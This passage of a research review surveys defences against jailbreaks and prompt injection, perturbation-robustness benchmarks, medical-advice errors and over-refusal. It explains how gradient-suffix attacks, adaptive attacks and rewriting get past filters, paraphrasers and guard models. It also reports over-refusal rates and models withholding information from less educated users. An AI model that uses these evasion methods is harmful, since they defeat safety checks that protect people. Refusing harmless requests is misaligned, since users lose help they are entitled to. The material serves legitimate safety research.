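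The defence exploits a weakness of the attack by Zou and colleagues, which adds a string of mostly meaningless characters to a request. Robey and colleagues found that replacing 10% of those characters at random cut its success rate to below 1%. If $\alpha$ is the probability that random changes disable the attack in one copy, the probability that the vote among $N$ copies goes the right way is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

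With $\alpha = 0.8$, five copies stop the attack 94% of the time and eleven copies 99% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.4$, voting makes things worse, because most copies produce the harmful answer. Five copies stop the attack 32% of the time and eleven copies 25%.

Robey and colleagues call their version of this result a certificate, but it assumes that an attack stops working once at least $k$ of its added characters have changed. The proof therefore depends on a property of the attack, which the attacker chooses. Jia and colleagues' certificate for word substitutions is instead a guarantee about the model that holds for any substitutions the rules allow.

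A jailbreak in ordinary language is less likely to fail when SmoothLLM randomly changes some of its characters. People can read a request with a few wrong letters, and developers want chat models to do the same for users who type badly. The greater a model's perturbation robustness, the more likely it is to understand a harmful request despite the changes. SmoothLLM still lowered the success rates of all four attacks that Robey and colleagues tested it against, including one that writes its prompts in ordinary language, but it also made answers to ordinary requests somewhat worse.

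### Rewriting the input

A more direct way to undo an attacker's changes is to rewrite the text before the model sees it. Gupta and colleagues trained a separate language model to do this for classifiers. They ran the TextFooler attack on the training data, kept every intermediate version of each altered text, and taught the rewriter to turn all of them back into the original. TextFooler then failed on 24.0% of film reviews, up from 4.8%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 92.4% to 92.0%.

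The rewriter also helped on tasks it had not been trained on. TextFooler's failure rate rose from 18.2% to 30.8% against a news classifier, but only from 1.1% to 2.8% on an entailment test. The benefit depended heavily on the rewriter's size. Averaged over five attacks on film reviews, the failure rate was 20.4% with no rewriter, 21.9% with the smallest and 45.9% with the largest, which had 3 billion parameters, so more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Gupta and colleagues did not test an attacker who targets the rewriter itself, and they advise anyone using it to test for such attacks.

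To defend chat models, Jain and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt. They took the idea from image research, where some defences encode a picture and then reconstruct it. The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Plain request | With the attack | Attack, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
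| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing almost completely removed the effect of the attack, but it did little for Alpaca, which answered nearly all harmful requests even without the attack. A paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning, so a harmful request stays harmful. Keeping the meaning is enough to defend against attacks on film reviews, but defending a chat model also depends on how reliably the model refuses the request in plain words. Some of Alpaca's small improvement came from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

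In a test of ordinary instructions, paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of the answers by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest paraphrasing only prompts that another defence has flagged. ADFAR, an NLP defence from 2021, similarly detects texts that look altered and makes random changes only to those. It was the strongest of the older defences in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues.

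Jain and colleagues also tried a milder change, which splits words at random into smaller tokens without changing any letters. It cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but the success rate of harmful requests without the attack rose from 6% to 11%. They suspect that the model had learned to refuse harmful requests only when the text was split in the usual way. If so, the model lacks perturbation robustness in a way that also makes it less safe.

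In November 2026 Niloy and Rahaman reported that the benefit of paraphrasing can vary a lot between models. Each model paraphrased the prompts for itself. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B. With only 20 prompts per model, the increase on Mistral amounts to two more successes and may well be chance. The improvement on Llama is also doubtful, because they scored these tests with the phrase list that had misclassified many of that model's refusals as successes. The true rate before paraphrasing may therefore have been well below 45%. They suggest that paraphrasing may remove wording that a model relies on to recognise a harmful request, but they did not test this.

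### Filtering improbable text

A defender can also look for text that nobody would normally write. ONION, a filter for classifiers, does this word by word. *LinkPrompt* (2024) describes a filter of this type that deletes each word in turn and uses a language model to measure whether the remaining sentence becomes more probable. If it does, the word was probably out of place. In *LinkPrompt*'s experiments, the filter was generally less effective against triggers designed to read naturally, and accuracy dropped heavily.

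Jain and colleagues applied the same principle to whole prompts. A language model gives each token $x_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it, and a prompt $X$ with $n$ tokens passes if

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) < T,$$

where $T$ is a threshold. The quantity on the left is the logarithm of the text's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, it is 2.3. If every token has a probability of one in ten thousand, it is 9.2. A long prompt can hide a strange passage, because 90 ordinary tokens and 10 strange ones average only 3.0. Jain and colleagues therefore also checked each stretch of ten tokens separately.

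At most 1% of the attack prompts by Zou and colleagues got past the filters. The filters also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions on average, a rate Jain and colleagues considered unacceptable. They had set the threshold so that every plain harmful request in the test set would pass, because the filters were meant to catch strange text, not harmful text. This defence therefore can't be expected to stop a jailbreak written in fluent English.

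The researchers were surprised by how well the filter held up when the attacker knew about it. They changed the attack to search for prompts that were both effective and probable, but as they gave more weight to probability, it soon worked no better than a plain request. They would have expected an attack on images to meet both aims easily. A shorter version of the attack did better, succeeding 52% of the time on average, and about a third of its prompts got past the ten-token check. Paraphrasing was easier to defeat when the attacker knew the paraphrasing model's parameters, because the attacker could then make the model reproduce an attack word for word.

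*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still lists both defences as hard for gradient-based attacks to bypass as of late 2023, and calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. It also reports that perplexity filters raise few false alarms, though the measurements by Jain and colleagues are less favourable.

### Training on attacks

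Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made against it. For each training text $x$ with correct label $y$, the developer looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that altered text. With images this takes only a few gradient calculations. With text, finding the worst change means a long search for every example, so NLP researchers often change the embeddings instead:

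$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(e(x) + \delta),\, y\big) \right].$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of embeddings for the text, $\delta$ a small change to them, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. This restores the numerical bound used in image research, but the altered embeddings may not match any real words.

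That drawback seems to limit the benefit. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested FreeLB, a 2019 method of this type, on a film-review classifier. The classifier's accuracy rose from 17.8% to 19.5% under TextFooler and from 20.4% to 24.6% under another synonym attack. The gains are small, though Jain and colleagues point out that FreeLB's inventors wanted better performance on ordinary text, not robustness.

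Jain and colleagues judged full adversarial training impractical for chat models. Preparing a single attack prompt could take hours, and attacks on language models needed 100,000 to a million times as much computing as attacks on images. Instead, they trained models on handwritten harmful prompts from the red-teaming data of Ganguli and colleagues. In the best case, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 96% to 95%. When they also trained one model to avoid specific harmful replies, it began repeating the same word in answer to almost everything. They did not try changing the embeddings, and left open whether an approximation to full adversarial training that needed less computing could work.

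### Adaptive attacks

By 2025 researchers had proposed many more defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve of them with attacks adapted to each one. In the original evaluations, attack success rates had been near zero for most of the twelve. The adapted attacks defeated all twelve, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. Two of the prompt-injection defences add wording that reminds the model of its real task. Against these, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three other defences trained the model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences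 using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a genetic search (the type Alzantot and colleagues had used for synonyms) and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked the successes by hand in case the scoring had counted failed attacks.

The defences Nasr and colleagues describe don't include random edits or paraphrasing, so their study is only indirect evidence about SmoothLLM and the methods that Jain and colleagues tried. But it is strong evidence that a defence's own reported results can be misleading, because testers had mostly reused old attack prompts or run a standard attack without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues write that image researchers had learned a decade earlier why such tests mislead, and that language-model researchers had since forgotten this.

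Defences are harder to test on chat models than on image models. On images, a program that uses little computation finds attacks better than any person can, so researchers could test a new defence by running a little code. On chat models, skilled people still regularly beat the automated methods, and gradient searches are unreliable. The technique carried over from NLP in 2023 was enough to show that refusal training could fail, but it is a poor test of a defence designed with that technique in mind.

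Jain and colleagues had instead argued from the same weakness that if attacks need a lot of computation, a defence that makes them need even more is worth having. They therefore wanted testers to limit the attacker's computation. They also thought white-box access was too demanding a standard, because companies keep their models' parameters secret, and anyone who has the parameters can remove the safety training directly. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allow the attacker a lot of computation, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They do not consider a defence secure if it fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors.

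The right standard depends on how bad a failure would be. Making jailbreaks slow and expensive deters casual users, but it is much less useful if a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier, so the older kind of attack applies to it. The attacker starts with a text that the guard correctly labels harmful and looks for another version that it labels harmless. The new version must still contain the harmful request, so the attacker has to preserve meaning, though less strictly than in a synonym attack.

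Lal and colleagues found that swapping synonyms in comments fooled the Perspective API classifier much less often than rewriting the comments with GPT-2. In the part of the test on detecting identity attacks, no other kind of word editing succeeded more than 8% of the time. A language model much larger than GPT-2 succeeded there with 48% of its rewrites, and with 57% when it first had to explain why the comment was toxic. The team shared the successful comments with the people who run the classifier.

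Some of the larger model's successes may not be real. It was told to keep the comment toxic, but in one example it only replaced a swear word with "insane", and a classifier could reasonably label the result harmless. Invalid examples are an old problem, and stronger rewriting tools make it harder to control because they change more of the text. The tests were small, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the gap between swapping words and rewriting whole comments is probably real, and it suggests that testing a guard model with synonym attacks alone would make it look much safer than it is.

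*JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports a similar pattern for eight chat-model defences, including three versions of Llama Guard. None stopped every kind of attack. With a small guard model called Prompt-Guard, nearly all attacks that start from an existing prompt failed every time, but two that generate their prompts from scratch still succeeded 55% and 59% of the time. Like a spam filter, a guard seems to recognise mainly attacks similar to those in its training data.

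Guard models remain attractive because a developer can put the same one in front of many chat models. Xu and colleagues note that safety training has to be repeated for each model, while filters and other external defences require extra computation for every request. They also found far fewer kinds of defence than attack, partly because an attacker needs only one approach that works.

### Influence in the other direction

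It is harder to find methods that began in AI safety and then changed how NLP researchers test reliability. NLP researchers were already using model-written tests, for example, before Perez and colleagues made them well known as a form of red teaming in 2022. Iyyer and colleagues had trained a network to write adversarial paraphrases in 2018, and NLP researchers were using GPT-2 to rewrite test sentences by 2021. The newer chat models added the ability to follow instructions, so Lal and colleagues could ask for a comment that was harder to detect, or for a particular new kind of abuse, without training a special model to write it.

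Raina and colleagues brought adaptive testing to text classifiers in 2024. A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had shown that NLP attacks could fail on chat models for reasons unrelated to robustness. Both teams drew on earlier work on images.

Raina and colleagues studied classifiers that are far too confident. Most attacks in the TextAttack library change a word and keep the change if the model's confidence falls. If a classifier gives a review raw scores of 3 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", its confidence is 95.3%. A substitution that lowers the first score to 2 reduces the confidence to 88.1%, so the attacker knows it helped. If all the raw scores were multiplied by ten, the classifier would give every text the same label, but its confidence would round to 100% both before and after the substitution, so the attacker couldn't tell that it helped.

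When Raina and colleagues distorted the confidence scores of a film review classifier without changing its decisions, its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Adversarial training can distort the scores by accident. One published method made the classifier almost completely certain of every answer, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5%. Most of these gains disappeared once the attacker rescaled the confidence scores. Raina and colleagues ask NLP researchers to include this rescaling in every test of robustness.

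## What each kind of test misses

People who write jailbreak tests have no reason to include a hurried, misspelled message from someone describing chest pain to a chat model, because that person is not attacking the model. A test made of misspelled exam questions contains nothing that a model should refuse. A model can do well on either test and still have the faults that the other is designed to detect.

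### Altered exam questions

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a project led by Meta, measured how much untidy or unusual input lowers a model's scores. They took six sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and logic, and asked each question in its original form and in several altered ones. They made four kinds of change:

- to words: typos, missing function words such as "of", words split or run together, and stray spaces
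- padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- added text: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrases of the question, written by GPT-4o

A change counted as semantics-preserving if the right answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to find it. A language model checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word changes and found five that broke this rule. Three human experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with the model 94% of the time. Invalid examples, which undermined many synonym attacks, are therefore a minor problem here, partly because the team kept typos out of equations.

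The table shows how many percentage points six of the eight models lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Score on original questions | Words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
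| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues report that average performance fell by up to about 21%. That figure appears to come from Llama 3.1 8B, whose score halved when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. Few people type questions that way, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model performs for ordinary users.

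The word changes are closer to what people do. Typos hurt GPT-5 the most. Opus 4.5 lost the most from stray runs of spaces and only 4.3 points from typos. The typos were heavy, since each word had a 50% chance of getting one. Word changes also look slightly worse than the rest in the table because their column shows the worst of six changes, while the others show the worst of three. Differences of a point or two mean little. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 1.5 points higher with extra spaces around the prompt, and it is hard to see why spaces would help.

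A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases, counting any change in order, even if only two neighbours swapped places. The rank correlation between the original and altered results, which is 1 if the order stays the same, was 0.82 for typos and between 0.63 and 0.67 for quotation marks and line breaks. So typos mostly preserved the broad order, but they often changed which of two closely scored models ranked higher.

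The team also ran a programming test, where word changes reduced scores almost to zero. Models copied stray spaces from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the code would not run. The logic was often right, so this failure differs from misunderstanding the question.

### Difficulty and sensitivity to wording

An average score can't show whether a model always fails the same hard questions or fails different ones depending on the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity from statistics. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of it. Then

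$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The first term is large if the model's accuracy is much lower on some questions than on others. The second is large if the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

As an invented example, suppose two models each answer four questions in four versions.

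| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right |
| 2 | 4 of 4 right | 3 of 4 right |
| 3 | 2 of 4 right | 2 of 4 right |
| 4 | 0 of 4 right | 1 of 4 right |

Both models get 10 of 16 answers right, or 62.5%, so each has a total variance of $0.625 \times 0.375 \approx 0.234$. Model A's results depend on the wording only for question 3. The variance for that question is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which averages to 0.0625 over the four questions. Dividing this average by the total variance gives a brittleness score of 27%. Model B's results depend on the wording for three questions, so its average is 0.156 and its score is 67%.

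In the real tests, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because the team ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from random differences between runs. A high brittleness score also does not mean many mistakes, since a model that makes only a few, each on a different question, would score close to 100%.

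### Newer models and lighter typing errors

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many testers do to save computing, so their results may understate what GPT-5 can do. It scored below Qwen3 32B on the original questions. With more time to reason, a model might work out what a misspelled question means.

The evidence for that is weak so far. When the team had Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its accuracy rose, but its average loss from the worst word changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, on four other sets of questions with a typo in 10% of the words. The typos lowered its average score from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with high reasoning effort. The paper used only 100 questions from each set for this model, so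 the difference between the two losses is less certain than the losses themselves.

They attribute the harm from typos to tokenization. A typo breaks a familiar word into fragments that the model has rarely seen, and these fragments take up a disproportionate share of its attention. Filler words such as "um" make the prompt longer but leave the other words intact, and they barely reduce accuracy. Fragments do harm only if they are unfamiliar. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, the errors typical of scanned documents broke up more words than typos did, but accuracy hardly changed.

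Spell-checking helped about as little as it had in Belinkov and Bisk's translation tests nine years earlier. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 13% to 30% of the performance lost to wrong-key typos but made the loss from swapped letters worse. Having the model correct the text itself cut accuracy on one reading test from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

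Some of the measured loss comes from typos that changed the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues describe their changes as preserving meaning, but they did not protect numbers from typos, and changing 24 apples to 42 changes the answer to a maths problem. On maths problems, right answers became wrong 77% of the time when the typo hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. The averages for GPT-5.4 include maths problems, so they probably understate its robustness somewhat. However, the typos also lowered performance on tests of reading and common sense, where numbers matter less.

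Even a few typos can lower a model's score. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), GPT-4o mini's score on a broad exam fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of the words had typos, and to 68.8% when 75% did. More than half of the total drop had already occurred at 5%.

A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how much it loses when the text is altered. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 28 open models at sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2 7B was the most accurate on clean text but lost 11.7 points to typos, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 1.3 and another model of similar size lost 25.9. These figures come from a single random set of typos. Model size doesn't help much in predicting the loss either. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) found no clear link between size and robustness among small open models, and in Brittlebench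 the larger models of each family lost only about two points less to word changes than the smallest.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released stronger models than those in these studies, so it is uncertain how much typos hurt the performance of the best models of December 2026. The results for GPT-5.4, though, show no sign that the problem was disappearing.

### Medical advice

Errors matter more in medical advice than on an exam, where a few lost points may not affect anyone. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered thousands of patient notes while keeping the clinical facts. They then asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test or other resource. Typos and extra spaces imitated patients with limited English or little experience of technology, and hesitant wording imitated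 patients with health anxiety.

All nine kinds of change made the models recommend self-care 7% to 9% more often, including to some patients who needed a doctor, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. Slang and dramatic expressions had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for women, even after the researchers removed every mention of gender.

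A second study from the same group found models making the opposite error. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on cases that GPT-4o had rewritten in a different tone or with the patient's gender changed or removed. It did not test typos. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewriting often made this worse.

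On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the patient's description was more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5 32B's fell by 15.9.

A rewritten case may call for different advice, which would make it an invalid example. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority gave the same recommendation for both versions. Models still changed their advice on these cases, where physicians would not have. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points of accuracy, Qwen2.5 32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 1.3, though it had been the least accurate on the original cases. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but the choice of cases almost guaranteed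 that.

The two studies used different models, cases and reference answers, and any of these could explain why the errors ran in opposite directions. Together they are good evidence that style affects medical advice, but they tell us little about the direction of the effect. All the models in the second study are well behind the best current models.

### Who gets worse answers, and who gets none

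Some groups make typos or write informally more often than others, so an average drop in performance can fall mostly on them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that every model it covers gave worse answers to users with less education or weaker English. The difference was largest for people with both disadvantages. Among users from outside the United States, it was much smaller for those with more formal education.

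Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. A jailbreak test might even reward this.

These studies are mostly in English. Zhu and colleagues ran one test in Chinese, in which keyboard errors lowered scores on maths problems by 30 points. Neither they nor the Brittlebench team covered dialects or languages with little digital text, where models may well give worse answers and refuse less reliably.

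Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, needs its own test. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A model might, for example, refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Suppose one model refuses 198 of the unsafe prompts and 75 of the safe ones, and another refuses 190 and 5. The first looks better on the unsafe prompts alone (99% against 95%), but it refuses 30% of the safe prompts, compared with 2% for the second. Everyday users would not see these over-refusal rates, because XSTest deliberately uses safe prompts that look suspicious.

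A missing refusal does not prove that a reply is harmful. This is also true when phrase lists are used to detect refusals in jailbreak tests. The same study used a guard model, WildGuard, to label refusal and harm separately in replies from a language model without chat training. When the language model did not refuse an unsafe prompt, its reply was harmful only 62% of the time.

Reducing over-refusal does not necessarily make a model less safe. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes training models on refusals that explain the reason but leave out the sentence that declines. The trained models refused fewer harmless requests, and their compliance with harmful ones did not consistently rise on HarmBench, JailbreakBench or two other tests.

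### What altered questions leave out

Brittlebench applies each change with fixed settings and does not search for the version that would lower the model's score the most. In the invented example above, both models average 62.5%, but an attacker who could pick the worst version of each question would leave model A with two right answers out of four and model B with one. Romanou and colleagues came a little closer to such an attack when they applied changes to Qwen3 8B in pairs, though they still did not adapt the changes to the model. Some pairs lowered its score on one exam by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone.

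Adapting matters even more for jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and most successful attacks kept adjusting to the model's replies. A test that applies only a set list of changes would therefore have made these models look almost perfectly safe.

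Tests that send a single message also miss what can happen when an attacker continues the conversation. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) asked models 90 questions about facts, ethics and safety, then gave them philosophical arguments for abandoning their answers. These arguments were not jailbreaks, but they show how further messages can change a result. Nemotron 3 Super gave way to a single message least often, in about 24% of cases. When the conversation continued, its position got worse in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for Mistral Small 3.1, which had been much easier to move at first. Part of this difference arises because a model that has held firm has more room to get worse. The study is small, and its judge agreed with a human on whether a model had given way only 78% of the time, but it is still a reason not to rely on single-message tests.

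A second gap is that a perturbation test needs an original with a known answer. Every item in Brittlebench is a question the model should answer, so a model with no refusal training could get a perfect score. A tester can instead start from harmful requests and check whether small rewordings change a refusal, as in *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026). That study warns that a model tested with one wording of each request can look safer than it is. But even a test with several wordings covers only the requests somebody thought to include and small changes to them.

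Brittlebench also doesn't measure severity. It counts every wrong answer as one error, whether it concerns a date or a dose of medicine. In the 2026 triage study, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues separated harm from overburden (unnecessary visits and tests). Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to send a patient to a doctor does much more harm than sending one unnecessarily, and that overall accuracy doesn't show the difference.

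Damage from a perturbation is harder to measure in long answers. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a typo in the prompt may leave most of a summary unchanged but alter one number, name or conclusion. A similarity score for the whole answer would barely change. The paper's method splits each answer into segments and trains the model to reduce the drift in those that move furthest from the original meaning. The usual jailbreak success rate also ignores how severe a failure is, while scores such as StrongREJECT take severity into account.

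### How much each gap matters

One could argue from Brittlebench that jailbreak tests are enough. Its paraphrases lowered Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points and the open models' scores by at most 1.2. If models can handle a complete rewording, perhaps only sloppy typing remains a concern, and software can catch some of that.

This argument has two problems. First, paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, more than padding or added text did. Second, GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may be easier for other models to read because it standardises the language. People's own rewordings may lower scores more, as the medical studies suggest.

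A better objection is that average-case noise is not an attack. The typo is accidental, the mistake it causes seldom helps anyone do harm, and the user can often ask again. This is a good reason not to base claims about misuse on low scores on misspelled exams, but the mistakes still matter. Someone who gets wrong medical advice may have no way to tell, and a loss of 3.6 percentage points in accuracy means 36 additional wrong recommendations per thousand.

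People who study perturbations can reply that far more users make typos than attempt jailbreaks, and that problems users face every day can be found without an adaptive search. This is true of common, moderate harms, but for the rare and catastrophic failures that worried Ziegler and colleagues, how often a failure happens is the wrong measure of how much it matters. Which gap is worse depends on what a model is for and what it could help someone do. A developer whose model is both widely used and very capable has to deal with both gaps.

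### Whether one kind of robustness predicts the other

One test would be enough if models that handle altered text well also resisted jailbreaks. The closest evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), which examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. It gives each of 26 chat models from 2024 and earlier an overall capability score and reports how strongly that score correlates with results on different robustness tests.

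| Test | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Adversarial GLUE (altered text) | 0.66 |
| A successor with stronger word changes | 0.46 |
| Jailbreaks written by users | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −0.43 |
| The 2023 gradient attack by Zou and colleagues | −0.28 |

More capable models did better on altered text and, if anything, slightly worse against jailbreaks. With at most 26 models, this is weak evidence that resistance to jailbreaks really declines as capability rises. The contrast between the two groups of tests is clearer and suggests that progress on one does not automatically bring progress on the other.

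These are correlations with capability, not between the two kinds of robustness, and they leave a wide range of possibilities. If two scores have correlations $a$ and $b$ with a third, the correlation $r$ between them must satisfy

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

For Adversarial GLUE and the jailbreaks written by users, $a = 0.655$ and $b = -0.314$. If both tests were run on the same models, $r$ could be anything from −0.92 to 0.51. That range rules out a strong positive correlation between the two kinds of robustness among these models, but allows a moderate positive correlation, no correlation or a strong negative one.

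The scores on altered text also mix robustness with ability. Adversarial GLUE measures accuracy on altered text, so a model that is good at the task can score high even if the alterations lower its accuracy a lot. Scores on the ordinary versions of the same tasks correlate with capability about as strongly (0.62) as Adversarial GLUE scores do. But in the comparison of 28 open models, the most accurate model was far from the most robust to typos, as measured by points lost.

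Separate studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Niloy and Rahaman tested versions of these three models, which allows a rough comparison. The first two columns show points lost with typos in 10% of the words, and the last shows what share of replies to adversarial prompts were partly or fully harmful.

| Model | Wrong keys | Swapped letters | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 15.7 | 18.4% |
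| Gemma 2 9B | 12.4 | 17.2 | 26.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.2 | 12.9 | 62.0% |

The model whose score fell most with wrong-key typos gave the fewest harmful replies, and the two rankings are exactly reversed across all three models. An exact reversal of three models happens by chance one time in six, and the pattern does not hold for swapped letters. Mistral also had less to lose because its score on clean text was the lowest. Niloy and Rahaman's judge had not been checked against human judgments either. The comparison gives no evidence that one test can replace the other, but it can't rule that out. Model size can't replace either test, since Niloy and Rahaman found that it did not predict jailbreak robustness among their seven models.

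*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that the success rate of the same attack on the same model could vary widely with the model's operating state. A correlation with jailbreak robustness calculated in one state might therefore not hold in another.

Perturbation robustness could make a model either harder or easier to jailbreak. Refusals that change with a slight rewording are a failure of perturbation robustness, and training a model to treat all wordings of a harmful request alike should make it harder to jailbreak. But the problem with SmoothLLM's random edits applies here too, because a model that reads unusual text well can also understand a disguised harmful request. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) split text into tokens in unusual ways and found that stronger models generally still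 did better than weaker ones. They note that in earlier research, text split like this kept its meaning well enough to get past safety filters. If a model gets better at reading unusual text but not at refusing harmful requests, a higher score for perturbation robustness could come with more successful jailbreaks.

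## Proposed common definitions in research, standards and law

A reader can't tell from the phrase "adversarially robust" whether a model copes with typos, resists jailbreaks or both. Researchers, the US standards agency NIST and European lawmakers have each tried to define more precisely what a model should withstand, but their definitions differ in scope.

### Why jailbreaks are hard to define

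Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks has become harder since it moved to language models, and that another decade of it may produce little progress. They say this is because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old problem of small changes to images.

Definitions are difficult partly because "harmful" has no formal meaning, so whether an attack succeeds depends on a judge's opinion. Attackers may also have more options than before. Researchers didn't study image attackers who could retrain the classifier, because such attackers could just train it to be wrong. An attacker who wants harmful text from an openly available model may well retrain it, since they don't care if it gets worse at everything else.

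Solving the problem is harder because there is no loss function for harm. Automated attacks instead optimize for a substitute, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to help, and they search over discrete tokens, which is inefficient. Defenders also lack a formal definition of the problem, so they can't prove much about their methods.

An evaluation can be circular if a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge. Both will tend to miss the same harmful replies, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

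Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They value demonstrations of real attacks, even if nobody can measure the harm exactly, but they want papers that aim at scientific understanding to study formal, well-defined problems. They ask how anyone can expect to solve the general problem without yet being able to solve the small ones.

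Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the forbidden answers are the same for every input. Rando and colleagues reply that harmful knowledge can take many forms, and that a user may be able to assemble it from answers to harmless-looking questions.

The third view is that layers of filters and monitoring may reduce the risk enough, even if no layer is secure. They accept that this protects users, but worry that complicated, secret systems keep outsiders from finding the weaknesses. The last view is that newer models are already harder to attack. They think this may be true of average attacks but see little improvement in the worst case.

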